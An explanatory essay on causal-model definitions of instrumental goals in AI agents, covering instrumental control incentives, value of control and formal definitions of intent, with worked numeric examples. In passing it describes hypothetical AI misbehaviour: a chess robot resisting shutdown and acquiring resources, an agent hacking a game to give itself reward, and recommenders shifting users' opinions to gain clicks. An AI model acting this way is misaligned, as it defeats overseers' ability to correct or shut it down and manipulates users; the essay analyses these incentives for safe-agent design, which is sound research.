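# Causal definitions of instrumental goals in AI agents, their relation to actual causality, and their use in safe-agent design

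## Means, by-products and the causal models that separate them

An instrumental goal is an outcome that an agent pursues because it helps to bring about something else the agent values. For a robot that fetches coffee, getting the beans is an instrumental goal. Such goals are a long-standing concern in AI safety because a system with a harmless purpose may pursue harmful outcomes to achieve it. Researchers have tried to define instrumental goals precisely using causal models, which are systems of equations that describe how variables depend on one another. This work has produced two definitions. The instrumental control incentive concerns the variables an optimal agent gains or loses by influencing, and the other definition concerns the outcomes an agent intends to cause. Both have to distinguish what an agent pursues as a means from what it causes only as a by-product.

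Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate the difference between means and by-products with a crime. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. The money is his goal. Burning the garage is a means, because he wants it only so that the insurer will pay. The destruction of the car is a by-product, an effect of his action that plays no part in why he chose it. Ward and colleagues show this by asking whether Bob would still want to burn the garage if an outcome were guaranteed anyway. He would not if the money were guaranteed, but he would if the destruction of the car were.

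Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave the worry about AI its current form by arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in the transcript published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, is a chess-playing robot that will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these serve almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some outcomes raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive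 enhancement, better technology and resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reports that Bostrom's 2014 book took convergence as a reason to expect existential catastrophe by default from machine superintelligence. These arguments did not include a formal test of whether a particular agent, in a particular situation, pursues a particular outcome as a means. Bostrom's thesis depends on whether an outcome would help the agent, but an agent may not pursue every outcome that would help it. For example, a chess robot with no access to its own power switch benefits from staying on but may do nothing to bring that about.

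Whether an effect is a means or a by-product does not depend on what the designer wants. The chess robot's resistance to the off switch is a side effect from the designer's point of view, but it is not a by-product, because the robot resists in order to keep playing. An unwanted effect that an agent pursues as a means to its objective is a goal-directed side effect, and the causal definitions identify effects of this kind.

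### Intended means and foreseen effects

Philosophers studying action arrived at the same distinction. *Instrumental Action*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, defines an instrumental action as one that happens in order to bring about an outcome, as when someone presses a lever to get a snack. On a standard account, a desire for the outcome and a belief about which action will produce it give rise to an intention, which causes the action. The intention specifies the outcome that the action is for.

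The problem then depends on what "intention" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three guises of it, taken from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe: intention for the future, acting intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. Ward and colleagues set out to formalise the third, which Anscombe elicited by repeatedly asking "Why?". Bob is striking a match to burn down the garage, and he is burning down the garage for the insurance money. Neither answer mentions Alice's car. Thompson (1998), cited in *Intention*, explains that the answers come in the reverse of the order in which an agent reasons from end to means.

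Ward and colleagues use "intentionally causes" more narrowly than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "intentionally", and a reader who misses the difference will find some of their verdicts bizarre. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house, and carries on after he learns that the water is poisoned. On the Encyclopedia's account, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm. By that usage, Bob destroyed the car intentionally too. For Ward and colleagues, an agent intentionally causes only the outcomes that figure in its reasons, so Bob did not intentionally cause the car's destruction.

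The philosopher Michael Bratman used two cases to examine what shows that a foreseen effect is also intended, in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. After much worry, he has decided that the military gain outweighs the children's deaths. Both men expect the same deaths and the same contribution to victory, but common sense holds that only Terror Bomber intends the deaths.

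Bratman's tests come from his theory of the role intentions play in planning. An agent who intends an outcome must work out how to bring it about, rule out options that would prevent it, and keep track of it, adjusting when things go wrong. Terror Bomber must work out when the children will be in school. He cannot also order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate them, and he must change his target if they move. None of this holds for Strategic Bomber, who could order the troop movement with relief. The tests also give the expected result for Bob. If the garage wall won't catch fire, he fetches petrol, but if Alice drives off to work that morning, he doesn't wait for her to come back. The tests depend on what the agent would do in altered circumstances, so they are close to the question about guarantees.

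The doctrine of double effect gives this difference moral weight. Its usual source is Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In the version by Joseph Mangan that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reprints, a person may do something with a foreseen bad effect if four conditions hold together:

- the act is in itself good or at least indifferent;
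- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Lack of intent to harm does not by itself justify an act. A doctor who aims only to relieve the pain of kidney stones still may not give a lethal dose of morphine, and plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect add a duty to keep foreseen harm as small as possible. Classing Alice's car as a by-product does not excuse Bob, whose end was fraud. Bratman separated the moral principle from the psychology beneath it, and the causal definitions are best read in the same way, as explanations of why an agent acts that do not settle whether the act is permissible.

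Two standing objections to double effect are relevant to any attempt to formalise the distinction. The first is the problem of closeness, which arises when a harm is so close to the agent's means that nobody can say with confidence whether the agent intends it. For example, it is unclear whether Bob intends the garage to burn or only intends the insurer to believe it burned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear resolution in the literature. The second objection comes from experiments by Joshua Knobe, which indicate that people are more likely to say someone brought about an effect intentionally when they disapprove of it. If someone diverts a runaway trolley to spare five people and it kills one workman, many would call his death a side effect. If the diversion instead spares a rare wildflower, the same people may want to say that whoever diverted the trolley meant him to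 die, though the causal structure is the same. A definition based only on causes and preferences avoids this second problem. I expect the problem of closeness to remain, as a question about which variables belong in the model.

Di Nucci argues in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the two-bomber case underspecifies both the facts of the two men's worlds and their psychologies, so hidden differences in either could be producing the moral verdict. Writing the case down as a model at least requires stating the missing facts.

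Legal definitions of intent can also include side effects. Ward and colleagues cite Hal Ashton's 2022 work on definitions of intent suitable for algorithms, which distinguishes direct intent from indirect intent, also called oblique intent by lawyers. An agent directly intends an outcome only if it desires that outcome, but it indirectly intends the almost certain side effects of whatever it directly intends, even if it doesn't desire them. In Ashton's example, which is similar to Bob's, someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the plane indirectly intends the deaths of those on board. Bob likewise indirectly intended the car's destruction, since he knew it would burn, but he did not directly intend it. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, so an AI system could have no harmful intent under their definition and still cause harm that it indirectly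 intends.

### A causal model of the garage

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides the formal tools by combining Judea Pearl's structural causal models with the influence diagrams of decision analysis. A structural causal model has variables, an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over outside factors. The equations are deterministic, so all the chance in the model comes from the outside factors. No variable can be a direct or indirect cause of itself.

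Ward and colleagues draw the garage case with four variables: Bob's decision D, the insurance payment I, Alice's car C and Bob's utility U. A fifth variable G, for the garage itself, makes the means visible. The numbers that follow are invented. Let the timber be dry enough to catch with probability 0.9, and let the insurer be willing to honour a claim with probability 0.8, independently of the timber. Bob can choose "burn" or "leave", and the equations are:

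- G = 1 (the garage burns) if D is "burn" and the timber is dry; otherwise G = 0.
- I = 1 (the insurer pays) if G = 1 and the insurer honours claims; otherwise I = 0.
- C = G: the car stands against the wall, so it burns exactly when the garage does.
- U = 10 × I, minus 1 if D is "burn". The payout is worth ten to Bob, and arson costs him one in trouble and risk.

Alice's car does not enter the equation for U. Bob is indifferent to it.

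A setting assigns a value to every outside factor. This model has four settings, since the timber is either dry or damp and the insurer is either honest or not. The setting with dry timber and an honest insurer has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

There is no equation for D because the agent still has to choose the rule for that decision. A model of this kind, with decision and utility variables, is called a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). Its graph is a causal influence diagram, which keeps the arrows and drops the equations. Here the arrows run D → G → I → U, with a branch G → C and a direct arrow D → U because arson itself lowers utility. No arrow leaves C. Everitt and colleagues consider only models with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole strategy for a task with many steps.

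A policy fills this gap by assigning a decision to everything the agent might observe. Bob as described observes nothing, so his only deterministic policies are "burn" and "leave". If he could check the timber first, the model would need a variable for the timber's condition, with an arrow from it into D. Everitt and colleagues call this arrow an information link. Bob would then have four deterministic policies, and the best would be to burn only if the timber is dry. That policy earns him 7.2 − 0.9 = 6.3 in expectation, compared with 7.2 − 1 = 6.2 for burning regardless of the timber's condition.

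If the timber is damp, Alice keeps her car whatever Bob does. If it is dry, whether she loses the car is undetermined until Bob has a policy, because C depends on G, G depends on D, and the model has no equation for D. Once Bob has a policy, every variable has an equation, and the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model. Each setting then determines the value of every variable, and the probabilities of the settings determine the probability of every event. Under "burn", for instance, Alice loses her car with probability 0.9 and Bob gets his money with probability 0.72. Pearl's methods for answering counterfactual questions then apply unchanged. A SCIM therefore represents a family of causal models, one for each policy. An optimal policy is one that yields the highest expected utility.

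An intervention replaces a variable's equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting G = 1 by intervention means that the garage burns whatever Bob does. The payment still depends on the fire, but G no longer depends on D. A soft intervention puts in a new rule instead of a constant, as a sprinkler that puts out some fires would. Interventions make the guarantees in Ward and colleagues' story precise. If Bob knows of the intervention before he chooses, his expected utility under each choice is as follows:

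| Intervention | Burn | Leave | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 0 | Burn |
| The insurer pays regardless (I = 1) | 9 | 10 | Leave |
| The garage burns regardless (G = 1) | 7 | 8 | Leave |
| The car is wrecked regardless (C = 1) | 6.2 | 0 | Burn |

Guaranteeing the money or the fire removes Bob's reason to commit arson, but guaranteeing the loss of the car changes nothing. The diagram suggests this before any calculation, since G and I lie on a path from Bob's decision to his utility and C does not. How the model handles the closeness problem depends on the choice of variables. If the garage and the car had shared one variable, "everything by the wall burns", that variable would have passed the test, and Alice's loss would have been part of Bob's means.

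### The world as it is and the agent's picture of it

Ward and colleagues allow a SCIM to describe either the world as it is (the objective reading) or the world as the agent believes it to be (the subjective reading). The subjective reading is the usual choice for judging intent, because what people intend depends on what they believe.

Suppose Bob's insurer went bankrupt last week and he has not heard. In an objective model, I is 0 in every setting, burning earns him −1, and nothing he does is a means to the money. In Bob's own model, the old equations still hold, so the fire is a means to the payout. We need Bob's model to explain why he struck the match and the objective model to predict what striking it will do.

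Objective and subjective causal models give different answers about intent in a case that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature. Louis plans to kill his uncle. While driving to the house, he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In an objective model, the pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are one event, which Louis wants. In Louis's own subjective model, they are separate variables, and hitting the pedestrian does not cause his uncle's death. Hardly anyone would say that Louis intended to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, and only the subjective model gives that result.

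The subjective reading is hard to apply to AI systems because, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, it is difficult to examine the causal model a real system relies on, if it has one. Anyone who infers a system's intentions from its behaviour has to intervene on the actual environment, and so works with an objective model. Everitt and colleagues likewise use their diagrams to predict how machine learning systems will behave when trained to optimise an objective in a given environment. Such a prediction can fail, as it does for Bob, if the system's model of its environment is wrong in a way that affects its choice.

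## Instrumental control incentives

The instrumental control incentive grew out of the value of control, an older idea in decision analysis. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could expect more utility by choosing that variable's value as well as making its own decision. Ross Shachter and David Heckerman described the value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI systems in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, where they said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable with positive value of control.

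The wizard's help is a soft intervention on a variable X, whose new equation g may use the same direct causes as the old one. X has positive value of control when

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \; < \; \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}]$$

The left side is the expected utility of the best policy π when the equation for X is unchanged. The right side is the expected utility of the best combination of a policy and a new equation for X.

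Bob's expected utility is 6.2 without help and 8 if the garage burns regardless (see the earlier table), so control of the fire is worth 1.8 to him. Control of the insurance payment is worth 3.8, and control of Alice's car is worth nothing. These values match the earlier classification of the fire as a means and the car as a by-product. But suppose we add a variable H for the insurer's willingness to honour claims, with an arrow into the payment I. Making the insurer reliably honest would raise Bob's expected utility from arson to 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8. Control of H is therefore worth 1.8, the same as control of the fire, even though Bob cannot affect H.

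Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected to the earlier definition because it implies that a chess-playing AI always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it cannot bring that about. The same problem arises for the chess robot that has no access to its own power switch. Everitt and colleagues had already seen the difficulty in 2019. They avoided the name "control incentive" because they wanted incentives to predict behaviour, and an agent's behaviour can only control variables that its decision affects.

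Value of control can still be useful when the model may be wrong about what the agent can affect. For example, a designer might draw a diagram in which a game-playing agent has no influence over its reward signal. The 2019 paper points out that in Super Mario World, the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to give itself reward. If a variable that the agent supposedly cannot reach has a high value of control, the designer knows to check that part of the model.

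A variable can also be worth controlling because of the information it carries. In another example from the 2019 paper, a machine learning system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It observes the step count from a fitness tracker but not the user's physical activity. The system would gain from better tracker firmware, since a more accurate step count would improve its recommendations. It would gain nothing from improving an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone, because that estimate adds no information to the step count. For this reason, the test for value of control first deletes the arrows into the decision from uninformative observations. A diagram allows X to have positive value of control if a directed path from X to a utility variable remains after this deletion.

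### Limiting control to what the decision can affect

Carey and colleagues separate two questions: whether the agent would gain from influencing X, and whether its decision can influence X. Their running example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Attendance affects the results, and student illness affects attendance. The lecturer would like to control illness but cannot. The decision affects attendance because some students will stay at home if the lecture is online.

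A single quantity, called a nested counterfactual, combines the two conditions. It is the utility the agent would get if X took the value that a different decision would have given it, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fix a setting and let the agent follow an optimal policy.
2. In the same setting, work out the value X would have taken if the decision had been some alternative d. This value is $X_d$.
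3. Go back to the agent's actual decision, force X to take the value $X_d$, and recalculate everything downstream of X. The resulting utility is $U_{X_d}$.

Averaging over the settings that fit what the agent has observed gives an expected utility. X has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is an observation o with positive probability and an alternative decision d such that

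$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \; \neq \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

Carey and colleagues stated the definition in this form and called it a "control incentive". In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues renamed it an "instrumental control incentive" and stated the condition for one given observation. They explain that the agent has this incentive if, when it could choose how its decision affects X independently of the decision's other effects, that choice would matter to its utility.

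Bob observes nothing and has only one alternative to burning, so each variable needs only one comparison. His policy is "burn", the alternative d is "leave", and his actual expected utility is 6.2. The table compares the two definitions.

| Variable | Best expected utility if Bob controls the variable freely | Expected utility of burning if the variable is as "leave" would have left it | ICI? |
|---|---|---|---|
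| Fire (G) | 8 | −1 | Yes |
| Payment (I) | 10 | −1 | Yes |
| Insurer's honesty (H) | 8 | 6.2 | No |
| Alice's car (C) | 6.2 | 6.2 | No |

If Bob strikes the match but the garage stays as it would have been had he not struck it, he gets no payout and still bears the cost of the match. If he strikes the match and only the car is spared, he loses nothing. The insurer's honesty H is the same whatever Bob does, so $H_d$ equals H and the comparison shows no difference. The definition therefore excludes the insurer's honesty, which helps Bob but is beyond his control, and the loss of the car, which he causes but does not benefit from. A separate concept, the impact incentive, covers both means and by-products such as the loss of the car.

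A difference in utility in either direction satisfies the condition, so a variable through which the decision lowers the agent's utility also has an ICI. This is one reason why the ICI can differ from intention.

The quantity in this comparison is what Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that travels through a particular intermediate variable. Putting a lecture online affects test results both directly and through attendance. The effect through attendance is the change in test results if the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been online. It is called "natural" because attendance takes the level it would have had online, instead of a level chosen by an experimenter. An ICI on X exists when, under every optimal policy, the decision has a nonzero average natural indirect effect on utility through X for some observation and some alternative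 decision.

### A recommender that shifts opinions

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that chooses posts for a user and aims to maximise clicks. Clicks depend on the posts and on the user's opinions, which the posts can change. The designers want the system to adapt to the user's interests, but not to make the user more predictable by polarising them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that learning algorithms on social media can gain clicks by changing users in this way.

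The following click counts are invented for illustration. The system chooses between a neutral post, which never shifts the user's opinion, and a polarising post, which always does.

| Post | Opinion unchanged | Opinion shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 7 |
| Polarising | 4 | 8 |

Only two of the four cells can occur. A neutral post leaves the opinion unchanged and gets 5 clicks, while a polarising post shifts it and gets 8, so the best policy is to show the polarising post. To test for an ICI on opinion, we keep the polarising post but give the user the opinion a neutral post would have left. Clicks fall from 8 to 4, so there is an ICI on opinion.

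If the system showed the neutral post instead, it would get 5 clicks rather than 8. If it showed the polarising post but the user's opinion did not change, it would get 4. The polarising post gets more clicks than the neutral one only because it changes the user's opinion, so the shift in opinion is a means to clicks. It is also a goal-directed side effect, since the designers did not want it.

Opinion has no value of control in this example. Value of control measures what the agent would gain from extra influence, and the system already shifts the user's opinion without losing any utility, so no wizard could raise clicks above 8. *Agent Incentives* describes the ICI as a refinement of value of control, limited to variables that the agent can influence. That description is correct for diagrams, since any diagram that allows an ICI on a variable other than the decision also allows it positive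 value of control. In a particular model, however, a variable can have an ICI without value of control, as the user's opinion does, or value of control without an ICI, as the insurer's honesty does.

An ICI must hold for every optimal policy, so its absence means only that some optimal policy does not depend on influencing the variable. The system may learn a different optimal policy that does. Suppose the neutral post got 8 clicks from every user, whatever their opinion. Both posts would then be optimal. Opinion would have no ICI, because changing it would not affect clicks on the neutral post. But a system that learned to show the other post would still depend on shifting opinions, because its clicks would fall from 8 to 4 without the shift.

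### Reading the incentive off the diagram

Designers seldom know the equations of a real environment, but they may know which variables affect which. A causal influence diagram, which shows these relationships, admits an ICI on X if at least one model with that diagram has an ICI on X. Everitt and colleagues proved a graphical criterion: the diagram admits an ICI on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility variable U.

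In the garage diagram, the fire and the payment lie on such a path. The car does not, and neither does the insurer's honesty, because no path leads to it from Bob's decision. The recommender diagram in *Agent Incentives* also contains the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. The diagram allows both to have positive value of control, but the recommender's decision cannot affect either. Apart from the decision itself, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the decision to utility, and the clicks do so trivially because they are the goal.

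Soundness, the first of the criterion's two halves, means that there can be no incentive unless a directed path runs from D through X to U. Without such a path, at least one of its two parts, from D to X or from X to U, must be missing.

- Suppose no directed path leads from D to X. None of the equations that determine X then uses the decision, directly or indirectly. In any given setting, X has the same value under every decision, so $X_d = X$. Forcing X to take the value it already has leaves utility unchanged.
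- Suppose instead that no directed path leads from X to any utility variable. The decision may change X, but no equation that determines utility uses X, directly or indirectly. Forcing X to take any value leaves utility unchanged.

In both cases, $U_{X_d}$ equals U in every setting. Their averages are therefore equal for every observation and every alternative decision, and X has no ICI.

The proof does not assume that the policy is optimal. If the path is missing, the decision has no effect on utility through X under any policy, including those of a badly trained system. The result was much weaker when the two posts tied, since one optimal policy still depended on shifting opinions. A designer who wants to ensure that an agent cannot gain by influencing a variable should therefore try to remove the path, for example by redesigning the objective.

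Completeness is the other half of the criterion. It means that whenever the path exists, some model with that diagram has the incentive. The proof constructs such a model by having each variable copy the one before it:

1. Take a directed path from D through X to U, and let every variable on it be either 0 or 1.
2. Set each variable on the path after D equal to its predecessor. Set every variable off the path to 0.
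3. The decision's value now passes unchanged along the path, so U = D. The only optimal policy is to choose D = 1, which gives a utility of 1.
4. Let the alternative decision be 0. Under it, X would have been 0. Forcing X to 0 while D stays at 1 sends a 0 along the rest of the path, and utility falls to 0.

Utility changes from 1 to 0, so X has an ICI in this model. The same construction works for any diagram with the path, whatever other variables and arrows it contains. The criterion is therefore complete, which means that any test that uses only the diagram and rules out more variables would wrongly rule one out in some model.

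Completeness does not show that the system under study has the incentive, because the copying model may be very different from the real environment. For example, suppose the neutral post gets 9 clicks whatever the user's opinion, and the polarising post still gets 4 or 8. The recommender shows the neutral post, whose clicks don't depend on opinion, so opinion has no ICI. But the diagram is the same as before, with a path from the posts through opinion to clicks, because opinion still affects clicks on the polarising post.

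This exception depends on an exact equality. If users with shifted opinions clicked the neutral post 8.9 times on average instead of 9, opinion would have an ICI again. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that when a causal graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent in almost every probability distribution that fits the graph. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that his result could probably be extended to incentives, but they did not prove it and were using earlier definitions. If a similar result holds for the ICI, a path in the diagram will nearly always come with an incentive, though it may be negligible.

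### Limits of the definition

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results cannot compare the strength of different incentives. A drop from 8 clicks to 4 and a drop from 9 to 8.9 both count as an ICI on opinion. The size of the drop can be calculated from the equations, but the diagram shows neither its size nor the direction of the incentive. In the first case, the recommender gets more clicks by shifting the user's opinion, while in the second it leaves the opinion alone because that gets slightly more clicks. A designer worried about manipulation would treat these two systems very differently.

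An agent may still change a variable that has no ICI in the same way as it would if the variable had one. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if variables are proxies for one another. Suppose clicks depend on a user's anger and not on their opinions, but the posts that make people angry also shift their opinions. In a diagram with separate variables for anger and opinion, only anger has an ICI. The recommender may still choose the same posts as it would if clicks depended on opinions.

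The definition also covers only one decision. A modeller can treat the choice of a whole strategy for a multi-step task as that decision, but then the ICI does not show at which step the agent uses a variable. The modeller can instead fix the rules for all later decisions in advance, which turns those decisions into ordinary variables with equations. The result for the first decision then depends on those rules.

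Finally, the modeller has to know the causal structure. Records of the recommender's behaviour would not reveal it, even if they covered both possible policies. They would show only neutral posts with unchanged opinions and 5 clicks, and polarising posts with shifted opinions and 8 clicks, never the other two combinations in the table. The records would be the same if clicks depended only on the post, with 5 for a neutral post and 8 for a polarising one. In that case opinion would have no ICI, because changing it would not change clicks. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to change opinions without changing the posts, or know from elsewhere how opinions affect clicks. *Agent Incentives* makes the same point with a pair of diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy but different incentives. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise report in *Incentives from a causal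 perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

Designers of AI systems know many of the arrows because they choose the objective and what the system observes. The recommender's engineers know that clicks determine its reward because they built it that way, but they would have to study users to find out whether a user's opinion affects clicks. The arrows in a diagram are also fixed, so it is poorly suited to environments where one event determines which variables can influence each other later.

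## Defining what an agent intends to cause

An instrumental control incentive applies to a variable and must hold under every optimal policy, so it does not show which value the agent wants the variable to take, or why the agent chose the policy it follows. Definitions of intention are meant to provide both. They build on the question that separated Bob's means from his by-products, which was whether he would still want to burn the garage if he were going to get the outcome anyway.

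### From removing an outcome to guaranteeing it

An early version comes from research on moral judgement. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, wanted to predict when people would say that an agent intended a death and when they would say that the agent merely foresaw it. Their method has three stages:

1. Draw the agent's choice as an influence diagram and find the policy with the highest expected utility.
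2. Find the best foreseen outcome of that policy. This is the complete assignment of values to the variables for which utility multiplied by probability is largest.
3. Look for a smallest set of variables whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. The agent intends those variables to take their foreseen values.

In the standard trolley case, an agent throws a switch so that a runaway trolley misses five people and kills one man on a side track. If the modeller removes the man's death from the diagram, the agent still throws the switch. If the modeller removes the five people, the agent leaves the switch alone, because throwing it slightly lowers her utility. She therefore intends to save the five and does not intend the death. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. She intends the trolley to hit him,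 since the five would otherwise die. She still does not intend his death, because she would throw the switch even if he survived the collision.

The experiment in the same paper supports the definition less than its high correlations suggest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 versions of the standard case, varying how many people stood on each track and whether one of them was the agent's brother. The questions included whether the agent threw the switch in order to kill those on the side track and whether throwing it was permissible. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three. But all 11 versions had the same track layout, in which a death on the side track is never a means of saving anyone, so the answers could vary only with what participants thought the agent wanted. For the loop case, the paper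 relies on earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch less permissible than in the standard case.

It is also unclear what it means to remove a variable that other variables depend on. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restated the test so that the variable stays in the diagram but cannot take its foreseen value. Under this test, Bob intends the insurance payment because he would not burn the garage if the insurer could never pay. Later definitions use the opposite change, in which Bob gets the payment without the fire. In this case, either change would remove Bob's reason for burning the garage.

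*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) made this switch and moved the idea from influence diagrams to structural causal models. It defines intention in two stages, starting with the intention to influence variables. The definition compares the agent's chosen action with an alternative in which some set of variables still takes the values the chosen action would have given them. If the alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, and no smaller set would make it so, the agent intends to influence every variable in the set.

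The second stage picks out a value. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to influence whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable when three conditions hold:

- the agent intends to influence the variable;
- the agent considers the value possible, given the chosen action;
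- no other value that the agent considers possible would give higher expected utility.

Survival, but not death, satisfies the third condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw that the condition fits some cases badly. A person who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win five million dollars, but it would be odd to say that she intends to. She might also be happy with any prize over ten thousand dollars, but the condition excludes these smaller prizes because a bigger one is possible.

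### Which alternatives to compare

The result can depend on which alternatives the modeller compares with the chosen action. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the action with every alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose which alternatives to include, called the reference set, and they explain why with the example of a philanthropist called Daniel. He can run a programme that would pay for 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that would pay for 2 schools and 5 clinics. He gets one unit of utility for each school or clinic and loses one unit in overhead if he runs either programme. He chooses the first, which is worth 8 to him, over the second, which is worth 6.

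Daniel cares about schools and clinics equally, so he should count as intending both. Suppose the reference set contains the second programme. If that programme came with the 5 schools that the first would have built, it would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than the first programme's 8. The schools alone would make him switch, so the smallest-set rule drops the clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the guaranteed schools are worth 5 and the guaranteed clinics 4, both less than 8. Together they are worth 9, so Daniel counts as intending both.

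Doing nothing is not always the right comparison. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent saves George instead of saving both Tom and Jim, because saving the pair would ruin his new shoes. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, which most people would call the moral choice, he also intends to spare his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, and therefore about what the agent intends. If an auditor leaves the moral alternative out of the comparison, they may miss why an AI system avoided it.

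### The viewer who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues built on the first stage of this account and rejected the second. Their example is a recommender that gets utility from watch time. A viewer watches if the content is addictive or matches her taste. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest utility, but its choice of content doesn't affect whether she falls asleep.

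An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose an evening is worth 0 to the recommender if the viewer switches off, 1 if she watches awake and 3 if she sleeps with the app on. She falls asleep one evening in ten. Addictive content then earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 on average, while dull content earns only 0.3, from the nights when she sleeps. If the viewer behaved under dull content exactly as she does under addictive content, dull content would also earn 1.2. The recommender therefore intends to influence what she does.

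The trouble comes with the value. The best possible value is a sleeping viewer with the app on, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second stage makes that the outcome the recommender intends. Ward and colleagues raise two objections:

- An agent can come out as intending an outcome that it cannot influence, such as the viewer's sleep.
- An agent can come out as not intending the outcome for which it chose its policy. The recommender shows addictive content to keep the viewer watching while she is awake, but that outcome is not the best one, so it does not count.

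A modeller could avoid the second objection here by using one variable for whether the viewer is asleep and another for whether the app is playing. "Playing" would then be the best value, and the recommender would intend it. The first objection would remain, because the definition would still count playing as intended on nights when the viewer is asleep and the content makes no difference. To exclude those nights, a definition has to distinguish between settings.

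### Building the definition in three steps

Ward and colleagues start with a single outcome. An agent intends to cause it if another action would be just as good as the chosen one, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. This definition includes the insurance payment and excludes Alice's car. It also handles surgery without any condition about the best value. Suppose a patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with it. A robot that operates does not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not be as good as operating if it were guaranteed to lead to death. If the patient survives, the robot intended that, because withholding surgery would be as good as operating if the patient were guaranteed to survive without it.

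Testing one outcome at a time can miss what an agent intends, as the example of a charity donor shows. Alice gives money because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which she does not care about. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5. One benefit alone would not persuade her to give, but all three together make giving worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she could get any one benefit without donating, she would still donate, because keeping the money would be worth only 4. No single benefit therefore passes the test, even though she gives for the sake of all three.

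The test fails because the other two benefits would be reason enough to give. Ward and colleagues therefore let an intended outcome belong to a larger set that passes together, provided that no smaller part of the set would pass. Each of Alice's benefits belongs to a pair that qualifies, because two guaranteed benefits are worth 8, which is more than 7. The newsletter belongs to no qualifying set, because any set that passes with it also passes without it.

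The last step comes from an example in which a spy in an enemy navy knows whether a minefield lies to the east or the west, and signals to the submarines to steer them into it. Sometimes the signal is lost, and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the direction of the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever the spy had signalled.

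Suppose the two locations are equally likely, the signal gets through with probability 0.8, and a hit is worth 10. Signalling the minefield's location is worth 8 + 1 = 9 to the spy, where the 1 comes from chance hits when the signal is lost. Signalling the opposite direction is worth only 1, from the same chance hits. Guaranteeing that the submarine always goes east would be worth only 5, because the minefield is to the east half the time. The guarantee has to send the submarine east in some settings and west in others. Guaranteeing the course only in the settings where the signal gets through is also enough, because it raises the value of the opposite signal to 8 + 1 = 9. The settings with lost signals add nothing, so a second smallest-set rule, applied to settings, removes them.

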